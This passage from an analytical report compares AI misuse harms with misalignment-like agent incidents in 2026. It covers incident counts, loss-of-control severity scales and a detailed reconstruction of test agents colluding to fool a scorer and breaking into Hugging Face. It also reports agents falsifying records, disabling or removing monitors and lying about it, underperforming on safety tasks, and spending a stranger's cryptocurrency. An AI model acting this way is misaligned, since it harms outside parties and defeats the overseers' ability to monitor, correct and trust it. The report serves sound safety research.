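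CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year by late August, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). That total overlaps with the 698, so adding them would count some incidents twice.

July's 306 incidents averaged 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented July as a record. June was unusually low, at 5.3 a day. If the Observatory still counts the same way, the daily rate rose steeply up to March, then fell and recovered. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also disclosed a break-in by AI agents, which may have made people more willing to post about their own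 incidents.

The News International reported that most of the incidents still did no significant harm, although the researchers said a growing proportion showed more severe signs of deception and conflict with users' intentions. "Severe" here again describes the behaviour. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed someone from the waiting list for a popular morning class at an Australian gym so that its user, a member there, could have a place. The agent apologised but could not put the person back.

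Other databases record the same months very differently. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), less than half the number the Observatory counted in July alone. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's entire July count into a single entry.

### METR's 44 incidents

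The second collection is much smaller and depends far less on what users choose to post. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it.
- 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
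- 2 came from companies that asked not to be named.

METR scores each incident on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that could resist people who were actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the 44 incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model graded some of its own behaviour.

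In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The incidents were selected, so these counts don't measure how often agents behave this way. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating and kept only those that seemed most interesting. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes about its models' failures more than how often they fail.

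Routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is the most reassuring finding, but it was likely because METR's collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that had successfully erased its traces would not be on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

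The finding also holds only where somebody is monitoring the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the agents in real time during the break-ins and other incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in the summer of 2026. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

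METR compiled the incidents for an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR unusual access, including to their models' unedited reasoning. The companies could also have withdrawn without public notice and could remove confidential details. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

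The assessment concerned "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. Its collection marks the incidents that came closest to what starting one would require. The METR scores are therefore a guide to potential severity through rogue deployment specifically, and an agent that cheats on a test can score high without harming anyone.

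METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. The Institute for Security and Technology reached a similar view of the summer's incidents, which happened after METR's assessment ended.

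### Scales for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed a scale that rates overall danger instead of single incidents. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It lists seven warning behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that differs from the intended one, and drifting from safe behaviour over time. The scale has five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

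| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0. Baseline | No warning behaviours anywhere |
| 1. Low | Warning behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2. Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3. High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more warning behaviours in one system |
| 4. Severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more warning behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
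| 5. Emergency | Controls have failed, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The February 2026 report took no position on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, reasoning that they had reached real systems and all involved acquiring resources without permission.

That rating looks too low by the scale's own wording. The institute found three warning behaviours in the UK case (acquiring resources without permission, deception and manipulation), and two are enough for Level 3. Three in one case is among the conditions for Level 4, though it is unclear whether a situation must meet all the conditions or just one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) separates Level 3 from Level 4 more simply, by whether people can still reverse the situation. They could in the UK case, since the maintainer refused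 the code. Level 3 therefore seems the best fit. The 698 incidents also support it if even a fraction are genuine, because the same few behaviours recur across many products.

Different factors raise severity on the three scales. A clearer screenshot can raise a CLTR score but does not affect the IST level. More incidents of the same kind can raise the IST level, even if each is trivial, but do not change any individual incident's CLTR or METR score. Better concealment raises a METR deception score, but it can keep an incident out of CLTR's collection because the user never notices anything to post.

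Harm is a direct criterion only at the upper IST levels. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead defines three degrees of loss of control by how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop. "Deviation" covers events whose economic damage falls below a US government threshold for a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, possibly at great cost. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

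Apollo's scale comes closest of these to measuring realised severity, but it is too coarse to compare the incidents so far. The gym waiting list, the attack on Shambaugh and the $270,000 transfer would all count as deviations.

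## The Hugging Face break-in and other agents that left their tests

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at the AI model host Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. Investigators traced the break-in to agents trying to cheat on a test, and they have documented the case better than almost any other misalignment-like failure.

### Cheating that stays inside a test

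Most reward hacking harms nobody outside the test, but it can make the result useless. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

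METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

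| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, 80% if it counts cheating as success, and 60% if it drops the five runs. So 16-hour tasks are beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the usual rule but within it under the other two. Dropping the runs also leaves only five results. R&D World reports that METR lost its data on several long tasks this way.

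METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far longer than the tasks in the test, so it is mostly extrapolation. The lowest could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated. Nobody lost money or data, but the test did not achieve its purpose of establishing how capable the model was.

Training can also make cheating more common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. Complex cheating became more frequent during that run, and the training reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. Yoshua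 Bengio, a Turing Award winner, similarly proposed in September that an agent becomes more likely to cheat again when a scoring program fails to detect the cheating and rewards it.

### How a stuck test became an attack

The break-in began with ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full ability.

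Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. Many had tasks they could not solve by the permitted method. Some of these agents discovered they could leave notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

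The agents soon worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task, but they believed that the scoring program would also read their records to check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer. They divided up the work, and some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the others. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

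The whole effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have stopped days earlier with the same score.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the damage. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, some internal data, and credentials for many of the company's systems. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also copied private test data into public datasets.

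The agents did serious damage at OpenAI too. Their activity had already knocked out the internal package store on 4 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model, and they used keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that agents also used four accounts on other companies' services.

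Neither company has published a cost, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in their inquiry alone. The two companies probably spent at least another $600,000 between them on investigation and repairs, since OpenAI rebuilt several systems and brought in staff from across the company. That would bring the total to at least $1 million, the lower limit for Substantial on the five-level financial scale. But the scale measures direct loss, and if response costs don't count, the financial harm could be close to zero.

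The potential harm was larger. On 13 July, agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed that the company adopt the change. Hugging Face closed the proposal without releasing anything. Customers could have been harmed if the code had been harmful and Hugging Face had accepted it and put it into a live product. The agents' known change was not harmful in this way, because it only sent a signal back to them.

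### When each company noticed

Hugging Face ended the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package store, and shuts it down |
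| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI points to unusual use of credentials |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes the link public |

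After its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI took about nine days to connect the attack to them. It had seen the first warning signs almost eight weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company had accidentally cleared the board when it rebuilt the package store, and agents set up another within days.

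Hugging Face had more obvious evidence because the attack was on its own systems. The daily totals in its forensic timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police. The company later said it did not believe that OpenAI had acted maliciously.

### What the agents were after

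Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. Many agents already had their flags and were confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would not have helped them much. OpenAI's account supports this finding, because it describes agents that continued the attack days after they had found the right flag. But OpenAI also calls the search for solutions a primary driver, and a popular explanation is that the agents stole the answers to their tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the incident in roughly this way in November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

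Neither explanation involves a wish to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents did, however, exceed their limits knowingly, as the term is defined here. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but took part because they expected it to help the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. It paused, and another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

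At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined also showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7% falsified small parts of them, in what looked like tests of the method. In the cases they saw, the investigators found reasoning about fooling the automated scorer but none about deceiving people. The false records would still have misled a person who read them.

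These findings have important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Some of the attackers had run on the same model, and the investigators warn that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, because the investigators could check the counts against the message board.

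### Other agents that went outside their limits

OpenAI's agents had also been writing since mid-May on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to those it had already shared.

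Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had mistakenly connected tests to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the first three dated back as far as April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort but failed, then read a user's personal information on an outside system.

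The table also includes three June cases that OpenAI published in October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată în criptomonede* describes them in detail.

| Agent or developer | System reached | Realised harm | Delay to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, wiki | A dormant German wiki | About 17,000 unwanted posts | OpenAI knew weeks before the September report |
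| OpenAI, data search | An organisation's internal system | Changes to the system, and 147,451 rows of non-public data downloaded | Unclear, up to about three months |
| OpenAI, hospital data | A government website | 24 years of data on hospital beds downloaded | Unclear, up to about three months |
| OpenAI, payment | A stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | One purchase, amount not given | Two to three months |
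| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A business with a name like the fictional target's | User data downloaded and records deleted | Up to about four months before disclosure |
| Anthropic, research model | Accounts unrelated to its test | Accounts compromised before it backed off | Up to about four months before disclosure |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A public source of software packages | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | Up to about four months before disclosure |
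| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | A third party's system | One user's personal information read | No figure |
| UK AI Security Institute | An open-source project | None found | No figure |

None of these cases has a published financial loss. The clearest damage is the deleted records and the software package that ran on 15 real systems, though the available accounts do not show whether the business recovered the records or what the package did to the systems. The agent worked around a block to get the hospital data, but this may have harmed nobody if the data contained only bed counts.

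The UK exercise described earlier, which involved an agent with false identities, comes closest to giving a rate. The institute recorded 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 14%). Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the agents were in a cybersecurity exercise and the figure combines two quite different models. But it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, which almost every other source in this area leaves out.

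The problem extends beyond American companies. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and set up unauthorised connections to outside computers.

### OpenAI's incident list

The criticism over the wiki led OpenAI to publish rules for disclosing misalignment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first disclosures under these rules on 16 September. Disclosure is voluntary, so OpenAI still chooses what to publish. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki or similar events.

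Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) points out that the first six entries were less serious than the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 occasions, one model in training left notes telling its later self to disregard its normal limits. Another left notes about concealing mistakes. In two cases models made up data or a source, and in the other two, agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to use.

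By mid-October the list had 19 entries. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but OpenAI often took months to identify or publish them. In October it published four cases from June, three of which it had not discovered until August or September.

OpenAI rated two of those four cases critical: the theft of 147,451 rows and the download of hospital data. It did not rate the cryptocurrency purchase critical, even though the agent spent someone else's money. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission, then decided that the owner had probably abandoned the wallet and that someone else might steal the money anyway. The ratings therefore seem to depend more on what an agent gained access to, and whether it overcame a block, than on financial loss. At the highest severity level, P0, OpenAI's system automatically stops the agent's work.

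Two incidents from early October fell below P0, although both weakened the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) explains what happened:

- On 3 October, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts from the monitoring system. A researcher had told it not to send messages, and it decided that this covered the alerts too. The monitor itself kept running.
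- On 6 October, an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring from a program it was moving, despite a warning from another agent not to disable it even temporarily. When the user asked about it, Astra falsely denied having removed the monitor.

OpenAI found both cases on the day they happened, much sooner than it found the June cases. It has not concluded that either agent was trying to escape oversight, and said publicly that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The first agent could have misunderstood what the instruction covered. The second case is harder to explain that way because of the warning and the false answer.

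OpenAI published two more unusual cases in November. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements in coding tasks that OpenAI described as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks described as capabilities work. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. In the other case, disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, so no email left the system and no harm resulted.

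The list covers only part of what OpenAI's agents have done. The company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity and is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it expects to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing at least 80 incidents. Most had not been public, and some allegedly exposed employees' personal data, Antipov reported. The suit also mentions Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces these risks.

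These figures can't be added together or compared directly, because one incident can affect several organisations and many of the notifications may concern trivial activity. But the gap between 80 alleged incidents and 19 published ones suggests that the published list greatly understates how often agents went outside their limits. It probably understates the worst harm less, since the Hugging Face break-in was already public.

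By late November, OpenAI had agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can withhold some material, and Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

### Faulty tests or faulty agents

One could blame these events mainly on badly designed tests. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, given agents shared file storage and let some run for days. It argues that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Anthropic's tests should not have been connected to the internet.

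OpenAI's data supports part of this explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The relative chance of a task coming up there was:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one a model had solved before. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if the tasks had been solvable, or if there had been a way to report that a task was impossible.

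But a faulty test doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company instead of giving up. The instructions told them which method to use, and their reasoning shows that many understood they were breaking the rules. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to join, so not every agent was forced to take part. Switching off a filter also doesn't explain why an agent started an attack that the filter would have stopped.

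The test is more to blame in some cases than in others. Opus 4.7 may well have mistaken a real business for its fictional target, which would make that incident closer to an accident. The early version of Opus 4.6 apparently tried to stop. The cryptocurrency purchase more clearly resembles misalignment, since the agent considered whether it had permission and found excuses to continue. Astra removed the monitor during ordinary work at OpenAI, so a badly designed test cannot explain that case.

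The research model's unusual training may have mattered as much as the test. OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents, and both abilities made the attack possible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part but accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. That does not show that it was less likely to join when it had the opportunity, because the available figures do not include how many agents of each model had one.

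As with the deletions, researchers could separate these causes by rerunning the agents while varying whether the tasks were solvable and whether the agents had a clear way to give up. If the research model attacked outside systems in 20 of 1,000 runs with impossible tasks but in none with solvable ones, fixing the tasks would remove most of the danger. If it also did so in 15 of 1,000 runs with solvable tasks, the model would be the larger problem. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

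## The two severity profiles compared

Misuse has so far done much more measurable harm than misalignment-like failures. The FBI counted $893.3 million in AI-related losses in 2025. Only two of the misalignment-like cases have a usable figure: the $270,000 in cryptocurrency that an agent sent to a stranger, and an estimated $1 million or more in response costs after the Hugging Face break-in. The FBI's total is about 700 times their sum. The true ratio is probably smaller, because almost nobody has published what agent incidents cost, and criminals would have stolen part of the $893.3 million without AI.

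| Case | Realised harm | Potential harm | Number affected | Reversibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup fraud (misuse) | $25.6 million | Limited by what the employee could pay out | One company | Only if a bank freezes the money in time; no known recovery | Strong: police and the victim |
| Grok images (misuse) | 1.8 to 3.0 million sexualised images | Many more images without X's restrictions | Unknown; very roughly 270,000 people | Poor: copies keep circulating | Strong on scale, weak on ages and consent |
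| Cyber campaigns (misuse) | Data stolen from dozens of organisations; no established financial loss | Identity theft on a large scale; disruption of a water utility | Dozens of organisations, possibly millions of people | None for stolen data | Mostly the developers' own reports |
| Deletions by coding agents (misalignment-like or accident) | Over 30 hours of disruption at PocketOS; 48,218 files lost elsewhere | Permanent loss of one or many companies' data | A few companies and their customers | Good where a separate copy existed | Good on what happened, poor on why |
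| Scored collections (mostly misalignment-like) | Mostly minor; one loss of about $270,000 | A small rogue deployment | Not counted | Mostly easy | Screenshots for CLTR's 698, mainly test records for METR's 44 |
| Hugging Face break-in (misalignment-like) | 41 servers entered; $1 million or more if response costs count | Harmful code reaching Hugging Face's customers | Two companies, and four accounts elsewhere | Good for the servers, none for copied data | Strong on actions, weaker on motives |

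The harm in the misuse cases is also harder to undo. Nobody can take back a stolen medical record or delete every copy of a sexualised picture. In the misalignment cases, Replit and PocketOS got their databases back, and Hugging Face cut off the agents after about two days.

This difference makes sense because a criminal looks for a target worth harming, such as an employee who can approve large payments. An agent that exceeds its limits does so in whatever system its task involves, which may be a wiki that hardly anyone reads.

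Both profiles have exceptions. Some misuse failed, such as the $2.85 million payment that a bank's back office stopped. Some agents harmed people who had no part in a test. In September 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that OpenAI said it could not notify those users, and that its agents had earlier caused a service shutdown at RubyGems, a community for programmers.

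Other agents came close to harming someone. In July, an Anthropic model that was practising tasks on random web pages submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached the police, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

Agents' actions may also become harder to reverse if people cannot stop the agents quickly. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in the UK exercise, very hard to turn away from its attack, even when the company told it that the developers were real. According to Parekh, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an escape from a test environment within 15 minutes on 20 September, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

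### What the MIT tracker adds

These six cases are a selection, so a larger dataset is a useful check. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses an export of 1,498 incidents taken from the MIT AI Incident Tracker on 10 June 2026.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
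| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The malicious actors domain is the closest match for misuse but probably does not include all of it. MIT reports that the tracker's classifier tagged about half of all incidents as intentional. If that half includes all 567 incidents in this domain, roughly 180 intentional incidents are in the other six domains.

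Treating the 314 incidents under system safety, failures and limitations as misalignment would be a much bigger mistake. The examples Giudici and colleagues give from this domain are two 2018 cases, one that harmed warehouse workers and one that harmed an aircraft's passengers and crew. A self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist also has a limitation rather than a conflicting aim. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) lists self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation among the systems that incident reports cited most often before 2023.

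The AI Incident Database usually excludes errors that occur only in tests, which also keeps out misalignment-like failures. MIT classifies 2% of incidents as happening before a system's release, which would be about 30 of the 1,498. The export also predates the Hugging Face break-in by a month.

The number of misalignment-like failures among the 314 is therefore unknown but probably small. If it were 30, malicious-actor incidents would outnumber them by 19 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the raw domain counts.

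### Severity ratings without a breakdown by intent

Giudici and colleagues break severity down by type of harm, such as financial or physical, but not by domain or intent. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. A rating of 1 includes incidents in which nobody reported a financial loss, so this count is mainly evidence that most AI incidents are not about money.

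The ten highest ratings are hard to believe. On the closely related scale described earlier, level 5 starts at $100 billion, and the FBI's total for AI-related losses in 2025 is less than 1% of that. Either the tracker's top level starts much lower or the model rated some incidents too high. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just one incident in 150, that would account for all ten.

If the ratings were right, whichever domain contained those ten incidents would have by far the worse financial profile. Ten losses of $100 billion come to $1 trillion, while 1,166 losses of under $10,000 come to less than $12 million. Giudici and colleagues do not say which domain the ten belong to.

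Giudici and colleagues' main ranking of harms doesn't settle the comparison either. It uses an index of how unevenly incidents are spread across the five severity levels, and environmental harm ranks first. Its index is 0.461, and it would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same environmental rating. Environmental harm is at or near the bottom for severity on another of their measures, so its high index means that almost every incident has the lowest environmental rating. They acknowledge that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity.

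The tracker's pages don't list figures for severity by domain or intent. Their interactive charts have filters for both, and one preset view shows the intent behind incidents with severe or catastrophic physical harm. A researcher could use the charts to produce a rough breakdown, although it would contain the classifier's errors.

In the nearest published finding, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that malicious actors have accounted for a growing share of the incidents that caused moderate or severe harm of several kinds over five years, but it gives no numbers. This is weak evidence that misuse is more severe per incident. Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, so their share of serious incidents would have grown even if the typical case had become no more severe.

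### Moving the doubtful cases

Several cases could reasonably go in a different group, so it is worth checking whether the comparison survives if they do.

Financial losses from misuse exceed those from misalignment even if the doubtful cases are classified differently. Moving the $270,000 transfer to misuse, because a stranger manipulated the agent, would remove the largest direct loss from the misalignment side. Also excluding Hugging Face's response costs would leave almost no misalignment losses. For AI fraud losses to fall to the level of the two misalignment-like cases, AI would have to be responsible for less than 0.15% of the $893.3 million that the FBI labels as AI-related. The FBI's label is unreliable, but the error is probably not that large.

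A narrower definition of misalignment makes it look milder still. Such a definition would exclude the 48,218 lost files and perhaps the business records that Opus 4.7 deleted, since both deletions may have been mistakes. The remaining misalignment incidents would include very little permanent damage.

Comparing malicious actors with all system failures, rather than only with agents that disregard their limits, can reverse the result for physical harm. The tracker gives the 2018 aircraft case a 4 for direct physical harm, which means mass casualties on the related scale, while none of the misuse cases described so far is known to have killed anyone. Failures could therefore appear deadlier than misuse, but the difference would come from engineering accidents.

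### Deaths alleged in lawsuits over chatbots

The deaths that families blame on conversations with ChatGPT are the hardest cases to classify as misuse or misalignment. In early 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The motion for coordination described eight of them, five of which were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

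More suits followed on 14 October, when eight US states sued OpenAI over alleged harms that included suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' complaints also cite rogue agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In the same week, the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old.

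None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death. An early coordination order did not address the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, and a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, settled before the court reached the merits. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let two suits over one murder-suicide continue side by side, ruling only on procedure.

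After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, OpenAI denied his parents' allegations and argued that his "misuse" or improper use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A suicide can fit the definition of misuse because a person intended the harm, but grouping it with fraud obscures the fact that the victim is also the user, often in a crisis.

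According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs instead blame OpenAI's "sycophantic design", which they say reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts by pleasing and validating users. If training rewarded users' approval more than their wellbeing, the failure resembles reward hacking, but it must also be knowing or persistent to count as misalignment-like. The best evidence would be logs in which the model kept encouraging a user after its instructions or reasoning had identified the danger. If the chatbot failed to recognise a crisis, the death was an accident caused by a lack of capability.

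The lawsuits mentioned by these sources involve at least eleven deaths:

- **Six suicides:** the five people in the motion and the 15-year-old.
- **Two deaths in a murder-suicide:** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. This appears to be the murder-suicide in CLTR's collection.
- **Two deaths in a shooting at Florida State University:** a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack. If the accused shooter used it to prepare, this was misuse.
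- **One death after a change of epilepsy medication:** ChatGPT allegedly advised the woman to reduce her dose. Bad medical advice is usually a failure of capability.

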